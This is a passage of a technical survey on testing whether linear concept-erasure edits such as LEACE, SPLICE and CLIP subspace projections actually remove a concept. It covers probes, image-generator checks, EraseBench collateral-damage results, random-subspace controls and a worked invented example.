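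| Edit | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 15.7 | 4.0 | 19.0 |
| Right-angled deletion | 0.8 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| LEACE | 0.9 | 12.1 | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| SPLICE | 0.8 | 24.3 | 0.8 | 13.4 |

All three edits removed most of the stereotype effect, and SPLICE preserved the most factual information. However, SPLICE raised the factual effect well above its original size in one model and left it below in the other, so preserving the covariance does not guarantee that the model's behaviour is preserved. In another test, Llama 2 7B had to work out which profession a pronoun referred to, and it did worse the more layers SPLICE edited. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge having no theory of when preserving the covariance should beat LEACE.

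### Measuring a subspace as if the parts were independent

A correct deletion can leave a lot of information about the concept behind, as in the gender probe's 90% result. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that doesn't penalise the correct subspace for this. In its example, a language model uses only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. One coordinate of its internal representation stores the verb and another stores whether it is singular or plural. Deleting the second coordinate is correct, but grammatical number can still be determined from the verb. The remainder therefore carries 0.88 bits about number, which is all the information there is, and reducing this to zero would require deleting the verb too.

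Guerner and colleagues therefore change the distribution on which they measure the information. They split each representation into a part in the concept subspace, h∥, and a part in its complement, h⊥, and treat the two as independent:

q(h⊥, h∥) = p(h⊥) · p(h∥).

This joins the complement part from one text to the concept part from another, even if the two never occur together. The language model predicts the next word from each combination. The measure is the mutual information, under q, between h⊥ and the concept value of the predicted word. In the example, both verbs are now paired with the singular and plural coordinates in the same 7:3 proportion, so the verb no longer predicts the number and the measure is zero for the correct subspace.

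The measure needs no probe because it uses the model's own output layer as a frozen readout. However, some of the combinations are unlike anything the model produces in normal use, so its predictions from them may be less reliable.

Four ratios measure how well a subspace isolates a concept, and each is ideally 1. Guerner and colleagues computed them for subspaces found with LEACE. The table gives their results for singular and plural English verbs, and the averages over all the models and concepts they tested. The concepts include French grammatical gender and opinions in restaurant reviews.

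| Ratio | What it measures | GPT-2 | Llama 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Share of the concept information that is gone from the complement | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Encapsulation | Share of the concept information found in the subspace | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Containment | Share of the other information that stays out of the subspace | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Stability | Share of the other information that survives in the complement | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.83 |

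For verbs, the deletion removed about three-quarters of the number information and did almost no harm to other information. For the restaurant reviews, the ordinary erasure ratio, computed without separating the parts, was usually much lower than the counterfactual one (0.27 against 0.74 in one case), so a correlational test would have undervalued those subspaces.

Guerner and colleagues also replaced the concept part of a representation to make the model choose a singular or plural verb on demand. This worked for English verbs almost as often as the unedited models chose the right verb, but it failed for French gender. Guerner and colleagues could not determine whether LEACE's imperfect scores came from correlated features or from the models storing the concept nonlinearly.

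If a subspace that holds exactly the concept exists, it is optimal by this measure, so the obvious approach is to search for the subspace with the best score. Guerner and colleagues could not do this because the score involves nested sums over infinitely many representations, one for each possible text. They could estimate the score of a given subspace by sampling, but a search would need a new estimate for every candidate. They left a workable approximation to future work and relied on LEACE, which chooses its subspace using the same correlations that the measure is meant to discount.

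## Generating images from the projected embedding

Some image generators take a CLIP text embedding as input. This allows a third test, which embeds a prompt, projects the embedding and passes the result to the generator. If the projection removes style, the image should keep the subject described in the prompt but not the style. The generator is a frozen readout, like the class names in zero-shot classification, but it outputs a whole image instead of a single label.

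Oldfield and colleagues ran this test with Paella, a generator that uses a larger version of CLIP with 1,024-entry embeddings. They projected text embeddings, whereas they had projected photograph embeddings for zero-shot classification. The generated images are therefore evidence about text embeddings, and most of the evidence about photograph embeddings comes from classification.

### Artists, penguins and New York

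For each prompt, the comparison is between images generated from the original embedding and images generated after deleting the noun subspace or the adjective subspace. With the noun subspace deleted, an artist's name produced only artworks in that artist's style, and other prompts produced little more than snowy or multicoloured textures. With the adjective subspace deleted, the artist's name produced portraits of the person, and longer prompts produced a plain penguin or an ordinary New York City.

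Deleting the adjectives blocked the styles of a range of artists, even when the wording of the prompts varied, but it also removed words such as "red" and "stormy".

Oldfield and colleagues give examples but no success rate, which makes the strength of the effect hard to judge. If a generator still imitated an artist in one picture out of ten, a set of 20 pictures would contain no imitation about 12% of the time. They also warn that small changes to a prompt or its embedding often produce a very different picture. Pictures generated before and after the projection can therefore differ in many ways unrelated to the concept.

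### What the generator supplies

An image generator always fills in details that its input leaves open. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) asked the generator Stable Diffusion for a musician playing the guitar in front of "a landmark of Paris". The picture contained both the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe, although the prompt named neither.

This matters most for style, because every picture has one. After the adjective deletion, the penguin still has colours, lighting and a photographic look. These could come from traces of appearance in the embedding or from the generator's defaults, and we can't tell which from the picture. Oldfield and colleagues deleted 768 of the 1,024 directions for most of their pictures, which were still clear. If they had deleted every direction, the spherical projection would have mapped each prompt to the mean μ, and the generator would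 still have produced a picture. A clear picture is therefore evidence of retention only if it shows something specific to the prompt, as the penguin picture does.

Conversely, the generated images may not show a style that the projected embedding still encodes. The generator learned from the embeddings of ordinary captions, in which a named style presumably has a sizeable component, so it may not respond to a small trace that a new probe could still find.

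The projection changed only the embedding, so the generator, Paella, could still draw in each artist's style as well as before. Other methods edit the generator itself. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used sparse autoencoders to probe the internal activations of generators edited this way, and concluded that a concept's absence from the pictures does not establish its removal from the model.

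### Counting words in generated pictures

Materzyńska and colleagues quantified the results of this kind of test. The concept they studied was written words, which a computer program can detect. They generated images with VQGAN+CLIP, which starts from a random image code and adjusts it until the image's CLIP embedding is as similar as possible to the prompt's. This method often writes the prompt into the image. For example, letters from the words appeared in the images for "peas" and "police".

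The experiment used three versions of the image generator. One used ordinary CLIP similarity, one computed the similarity after the projection that keeps spelling, and one computed it after the projection that drops spelling. Each version generated images for 1,000 English words and 1,000 nonsense strings. A text-recognition program then searched the images for words. A word counted as detected if it covered more than 10% of the image and shared at least two letters with the prompt.

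The detection rate was 54.9 percentage points higher with the projection that keeps spelling than with the one that drops it, and 25.4 points higher than with ordinary CLIP. The rate for the projection that drops spelling was close to zero, so the other two must have been roughly 55% and 30%. With 2,000 images per version, sampling error is about one point. The gap was wider for real words than for nonsense strings, which Materzyńska and colleagues attribute to nonsense strings having no visual meaning.

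The counting rule makes this much stronger evidence than a few chosen pictures, but it has gaps of its own:

- **Unreadable writing doesn't count.** Pictures drawn with the spelling-dropping projection still contained textures that looked like text, closer to Asian scripts than to the Latin alphabet.
- **Nor does the rest of the picture.** When Materzyńska and colleagues trained the projection without the penalty that keeps it close to orthogonal, the pictures collapsed into a single pattern on a red background. Such pictures contain no words, so on this measure the useless projection does as well as the good one.

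A rate near zero can also occur when measurable spelling information remains, since CLIP still recognized words well above chance after the same projection. Optimization does not favor letters when the projected similarity barely depends on them, so the rate mainly measures whether spelling still influences the generated images.

### CLIP as the judge

A program that reads only text can't recognise a cat or the style of Monet in a picture, so many researchers use CLIP to evaluate generated pictures. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) lists three widely used measures. Erasure success rate is the share of pictures without the concept. CLIP score is the average similarity between pictures and their prompts. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the generated pictures are, as a group, from a reference set, using features from an image-recognition network.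 Most studies that use these measures edit the generator's weights instead of projecting its input, but the measures work the same way in both cases.

The usual procedure is to generate images of a concept and classify them zero-shot with CLIP. After successful erasure, accuracy should be low for the erased concept and high for the others. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025), for instance, treats lower CLIP accuracy on the target concept as evidence of stronger erasure.

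The result of zero-shot classification depends on the list of labels. Suppose a blurred picture of something furry has a similarity of 0.24 with "cat", 0.20 with "dog" and 0.15 with "car". CLIP labels it a cat. If the list also contains "lynx", with a similarity of 0.25, CLIP labels it a lynx, and the cat concept appears to have been removed. Shi and colleagues found this problem with automatic detectors. When they rechecked pictures judged to be in the style of Georges Seurat, the result was sensitive to a competing label, "pointillism". They also found that detectors can give high scores to textures or fragments, such as cat fur without a cat.

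Using CLIP as the judge also introduces CLIP's own errors. CLIP responds to text in images, so it may classify a picture of an empty street as a cat if "cat" is painted on a wall. It also can't reliably check whether a generator gave each object the right colour.

The problem is worse when the generator and the judge share a text encoder. If the encoder gives two painters' names nearly the same embedding, the generator will produce similar styles for both, and the judge will not detect a mismatch. Fuchi and Takagi therefore chose judges that did not use Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, although some were other CLIP models.

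Newer studies often judge images with several models. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses a nudity detector, an artist classifier, an ImageNet classifier for four objects and a vision-language model that answers a yes-or-no question for five more. It uses CLIP only to score how well images match their prompts overall. An artist's style counts as present if it is among the classifier's ten most likely labels, but one of the four ImageNet objects counts only if it is the most likely label. The same erasure success rate would therefore be stronger evidence of removal for an artist than for one of these objects.

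### Damage to similar concepts

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, used CLIP to test whether erasing one concept also damages others. Their benchmark, EraseBench, pairs each erased concept with similar ones that the model should still be able to generate, such as "cat" with "tiger" and "cheetah". They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated ten images for each of more than ten prompts per concept. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten erased objects and 15 erased artists.

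| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

UCE did the least damage to similar concepts but also removed the least of the concepts it was meant to erase. Receler was the best at erasing artists, but it also lost two-thirds of the accuracy on similar artists. For example, models were worse at reproducing Albrecht Altdorfer's style after Hieronymus Bosch was removed. Erasure was also weaker for synonyms such as "kitten". After UCE, CLIP still recognised the object in 68.3% of images generated from synonyms, against 41.8% for the object's own name.

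The damage also appears in tests that don't use CLIP as the judge. Amara and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 write questions about each prompt and answer them from the picture. For concepts that should have survived, the share of correct answers fell from 77.6% to between 67.9% and 74.3% for the three methods they tested. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures also preferred the quality of the unedited model's pictures.

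The two automatic judges, CLIP and Gemini, gave different results for which method did the least damage. On similar objects, UCE scored far higher than AdvUnlearn with CLIP. With Gemini, on questions only about whether the object was present, UCE scored 80.3% and AdvUnlearn 83.1%, compared with 89.0% for the unedited model. The Gemini test covered only four erased concepts, so this may be chance, but a ranking from a single judge deserves caution.

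Many evaluations would have missed the damage because they test only unrelated concepts. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, reviewed nine papers that introduced erasure methods. Six tested whether unrelated concepts survived, and none tested visually similar ones. They also tested five methods themselves and found that most preserved similar concepts less well than randomly chosen ones.

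Fuchi and Takagi show that the usual measures do little to separate methods. They compared 11 methods on captions of everyday scenes, dividing each edited model's CLIP score by the original's and capping the result at 1. When the methods erased objects, ten of the 11 scored between 0.964 and 1. A similar ratio for image quality, based on a distance between generated and real pictures, was above 0.94 for nine of those ten. But the same ten scored between 0.485 and 0.957 on another test, which used prompts that named the erased object. It compared captions of the edited and original models' pictures, and gave zero if the object was still there.

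One reason is that CLIP scores hardly move when an edit ruins only a few pictures. Suppose a picture that matches its caption has a similarity of 0.25 and a mismatched one has 0.18. If an edit ruins one picture in 20, the average falls only to 0.2465, or 98.6% of the original. If the ruined pictures all show things similar to the erased concept, a set of everyday captions will include few of those things. For this reason, *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) adds a separate measure that checks, for example, whether a model can still draw a camera after "gun" is erased.

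Oldfield and colleagues' cranberry juice example was a test of this kind, because the juice looks like blood but should still appear after gore is removed. A comparable test of their artist subspace would use related styles. EraseBench suggests that these are at greater risk, since every method in the table damaged similar artists more than similar objects. Blocking the style of Qi Baishi, who was not on the list of names, is a success if the aim is to stop imitation of artists in general, but collateral damage if the aim is to remove only the listed artists.

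## Controls and how to read the tests together

Every result so far depends partly on factors other than the concept, such as how many directions the edit deletes and how easily a probe memorises its examples. A control repeats the test without the concept to show how much of the result these factors explain.

### A random subspace of the same size

The simplest control replaces the learned subspace with a random one of the same dimension k. On average, a random subspace keeps k/d of any vector's squared length, where d is the embedding dimension. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) explains that the squared length is a sum over d perpendicular directions, so each random direction accounts for about 1/d of it. For the noun projection that Oldfield and colleagues used on ViT-B/32, k/d is 500/512, or 97.7%. In ViT-L/14, 500 directions make up only 65% of the space.

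The share varies little from one random subspace to the next. *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026) proves that it follows a beta distribution, whose standard deviation is

√(2p(1 − p)/(d + 2)), with p = k/d.

A random subspace of 500 out of 512 directions retains on average 97.7% of a vector's squared length, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. For 64 directions, the average is 12.5% and the standard deviation is 2.1 points. A noun subspace with k = 500 that retained 98% of the nouns' squared length would therefore do no better than chance. If it retained only 90% of the adjectives' squared length, it would be far outside the random range.

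Accuracy has no such formula, so one has to delete random directions and repeat the test. *Amnesic Probing* introduced this control for word prediction, and Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran it on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Unmodified BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly. The table gives its accuracy after deleting each of three kinds of grammatical information, and after deleting the same number of random directions instead.

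| Information deleted | Nullspace projection | Same number at random | LEACE | Same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

The fall from 94.1% to 8.7% after nullspace projection is not strong evidence that BERT relies on grammatical relations. Nullspace projection used 779 directions and BERT's embeddings have 768 entries, so removing the same number of random directions erased the embeddings entirely. LEACE deleted only 41 directions, and deleting 41 random directions did almost no damage, so LEACE's smaller effect is better evidence.

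A second control from *Amnesic Probing* gives the deleted labels back to the model and trains its final layer to use them. If the edit removed only the concept, accuracy should recover. For grammatical relations, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that accuracy returned to 96.6% after LEACE but only 87.1% after nullspace projection, which had evidently removed other information too.

A random subspace matches the learned one in dimension but not in the length it removes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own experiment, where the learned subspace held a much larger share of the squared length than the k/d expected of a random one. Removing the learned subspace could then have a bigger effect than the random control simply because the model uses the learned directions a lot. To control for this, Jiang (2026), in *Refit the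 Probe*, also tested random directions along which the data varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Deleting one of these reduced the model's accuracy above chance by at most 0.4%.

A control that uses random subspaces should report the spread over many draws, because a single draw could make a learned subspace look special or useless by luck. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept small random subspaces of a language model's embeddings and found that even three dimensions could match the full model's accuracy or fall far below it, depending on the draw.

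Zeng compared the span of CLIP's class names with two controls of the same dimension, a random subspace and a PCA subspace of the image embeddings. The class-name subspace consistently gave higher accuracy than the PCA subspace, so its advantage doesn't come from its dimension or from capturing the most variation.

### Sweeping over k

The effects of deleting learned directions and random ones both vary with k, the number deleted, so a test at a single k shows only part of the comparison. Jiang trained small networks with 128-entry internal vectors on tasks such as counting the depth of nested brackets. In a transformer, deleting 32 learned directions removed 83% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting 32 random ones removed 4%. With 100 directions, the losses were 93% and 59%. Deleting more directions reduced accuracy further but gave weaker evidence that the learned directions were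 special, because the gap between learned and random directions was smaller.

A sweep also shows the trade-off between removal and retention. Saillenfest and Lemberger say no dimension is best for every purpose. They suggest either setting a limit on how much of the concept may remain and keeping as many directions as the limit allows, or plotting removal and retention against the number of directions kept and looking for a plateau. Anyone who chooses k from the curve should report results on examples not used to choose it.

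### Words and images not used in fitting

An edit can also work on the data used to fit it and fail on new data. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026) applied LEACE to features from an image network. Probe accuracy was about 51%, near chance, on the fitting sample, but 58.5% to 59.8% on held-out data. On the fitting sample, when both the edit and a directly solved linear probe used single precision, rounding errors let the probe reach 83% to 96%, although a probe trained by gradient descent stayed near chance. The paper recommends fitting the edit in double precision and testing it with a directly solved probe.

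How one splits the data also matters. Oldfield and colleagues' list of artists has surnames as separate entries, so a random split could put an artist's full name in one half and their surname in the other. A fairer split would keep all the entries for one artist, or all the photographs of one object, on the same side.

### A probe trained on random labels

High probe accuracy can reflect the probe's capacity to memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured this by giving every distinct word a random label and training the probe to predict it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the resulting measure as

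selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

Suppose a collection has many pictures of each of 50 objects, most objects appear in only one style, and the training and test pictures show the same objects. A probe that predicts style with 75% accuracy after a projection may have memorized each object's usual style. One way to test this is to assign each object a random style label and retrain the probe. If it reaches 70% accuracy on the random labels, as little as 5 points of the original accuracy may reflect information about style.

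*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this measure because the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task hardly resembles a real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probe read a randomly initialised network instead of a trained one. Accuracy on the control therefore depends on the embeddings as well as the probe, and anyone who uses the control after a projection should train it on the projected embeddings.

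### Comparing methods at equal damage

Even with these controls, one method may remove more of a concept than another only because it does more damage. Avitan and colleagues designed their July 2026 evaluation of MANCE to prevent this. They measure leakage with a new probe, and they measure damage by how far accuracy falls for probes trained on control concepts, such as profession when the target is gender. For each method, they report the edit with leakage closest to zero among those that lower control accuracy by no more than a set limit of 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points.

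Some methods have no edit within the limit for some concepts. A method's coverage is the number of concepts for which it has one, and its average leakage includes only those concepts.

For CLIP ViT-B/32, Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 facial attributes in turn. They ran the test once with the five other attributes least correlated with the erased one as controls, and once with the five most correlated. The table covers the harder test, with the most correlated controls. An attribute counts as "at chance" if the probe's accuracy is within half a point of the majority rate.

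| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | Covered | At chance | Leakage, 10-point limit | Covered | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 3.9 | 20 | 11 | 6.4 | 40 | 16 |
| Nullspace projection | 5.8 | 40 | 26 | 5.5 | 40 | 26 |
| Obliviator | 0.0 | 2 | 2 | 0.0 | 34 | 34 |
| MANCE++ | 0.5 | 19 | 15 | 1.7 | 40 | 36 |

Obliviator's leakage of zero at the 1-point limit is an average over two attributes. LEACE makes the same edit at every limit, but its average leakage rises at the looser limit because that limit admits 20 more attributes, which are harder to erase. MANCE++, the full version of Avitan and colleagues' method, does best at the 10-point limit, but nullspace projection brings more attributes to chance at the 1-point limit, 26 against 15.

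Coverage can be hard to determine. For the 39 text settings at the 1-point limit, one of Avitan and colleagues' tables lists Obliviator with zero leakage on 13 covered settings, while another lists it with 4.3 points of leakage on all 39. Which edits meet the strictest limit also depends partly on chance, because with 300 test images and a control accuracy of about 80%, the average over five attributes has a standard error of about one point.

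### One invented projection, all the tests

In this invented example, every accuracy follows from the stated numbers. The pictures are painted and photographed cats and dogs in equal numbers, and each picture's embedding has 100 entries. Each entry has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 unless stated otherwise.

- The first entry averages 1.5 for cats and −1.5 for dogs.
- The second averages 2 for paintings and −2 for photographs.
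- The third averages 0.5 for paintings and −0.5 for photographs.
- Ten more average zero for both styles, but their standard deviation is 1.5 for paintings.
- The other 87 are pure noise.

The embeddings of "cat" and "dog" differ by 1 in the first entry and 0.25 in the second, so style affects the labels a little. The projection, learned from style words, deletes the second entry. The control deletes one random direction. We assume values for the retained fractions of words not used to fit the projection.

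| Test | Before | After | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained fraction, style words | 100% | 55% | 99% |
| Retained fraction, nouns | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Zero-shot class accuracy | 90% | 93% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 83% | 93% | 83% |
| New linear probe for class | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Zero-shot style accuracy, phrases used in fitting | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| Zero-shot style accuracy, new phrases | 98% | 59% | 98% |
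| New linear probe for style | 98% | 69% | 98% |
| Best nonlinear probe for style | 99% | 85% | 99% |

Chance is 50% in every accuracy row, and a style probe trained on random labels would also score about 50% on new pictures.

The retained fractions show that the projection targets style words, since a random deletion would leave 99% of their squared length. Class accuracy rises by three points and worst-group accuracy by ten. The new class probe scores 93% both before and after the projection, so the embedding gained no class information, and accuracy rose because style no longer affects the class-name scores.

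The four style tests give different results for the same edit. The fitted phrases (50%) differ only along the deleted entry, so they score every picture the same. The new phrases (59%) also differ by 0.1 in the third entry and by 0.2 in an entry of pure noise, so they pick up a faint trace of style. The linear probe (69%) gives the third entry full weight, and the nonlinear probe (85%) also uses the ten entries with unequal spread.

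A sweep over the number of deleted entries locates the remaining concept information. Deleting the third entry too brings the linear probe to 50% and the nonlinear one to 81%. Also deleting the ten entries with unequal spread, for 12 in total, brings both probes to 50% and leaves class accuracy at 93%. Deleting 12 random entries instead would leave the linear probe at about 97%. In real embeddings, the later directions usually carry some class information too.

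### Patterns of results

Single results are often ambiguous, but combinations narrow down what happened.

| Pattern | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy unchanged, concept probe still succeeds | The class names still work, but the concept is still there | Whether the edit did more than a random deletion |
| Class accuracy up, concept still decodable | The edit corrected the class scores without removing the concept | Worst-group accuracy, and how often each label occurs |
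| Zero-shot concept accuracy at chance, linear probe succeeds | The edit deleted the directions that captions use | Phrases that played no part in the fitting |
| Linear probe at chance, nonlinear probe succeeds | Linear guardedness, at least approximately | Differences in spread between the groups |
| Class accuracy down, new class probe unchanged | Class information moved but survived | Whether the final classifier will be re-fitted |
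| Class accuracy down, and equally down after random deletions | The edit is too large to give evidence about the concept | A smaller k |
| Worst-group accuracy up, average well down | Possibly only general damage | The accuracy of random guessing |
| Concept probe at chance on fitting data, above it on new data | The edit does not fully generalise | A larger fitting sample |
| Concept probe no better than guessing from the class | Either removal or a concept hidden behind the class | Data in which class and concept are unrelated |

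### Matching the tests to the purpose

If the edited embeddings will feed a fixed model, the best test is to run that model on them. For CLIP with fixed class names, this means measuring zero-shot accuracy and worst-group accuracy on conflict images, with the embeddings rescaled as they will be in use. For an image generator, it means checking generated pictures, including pictures of similar concepts that the edit should preserve. Information that a new probe could recover matters little while the model stays fixed, but the results no longer apply once someone retrains or replaces it.

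If users will train a new classifier on the edited embeddings, the test should include training one of the same kind, with the same penalty on large weights. A linear probe for the concept is the natural removal test if the new classifier is linear, but it is too weak if the classifier is a neural network. Evaluators should also measure the gaps between groups within each class after re-fitting, since Belrose and colleagues found that most of a gender gap returned at that stage.

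Showing that the information is gone requires much more evidence. A hospital that shares embeddings of X-rays, for example, cannot control which classifiers the recipients will train. It would need several kinds of nonlinear probe, many held-out examples and a test of statistical dependence that trains no probe. It should also report the most successful attack instead of the average. The class-invariance score and zero-shot accuracy add almost no evidence for this claim.
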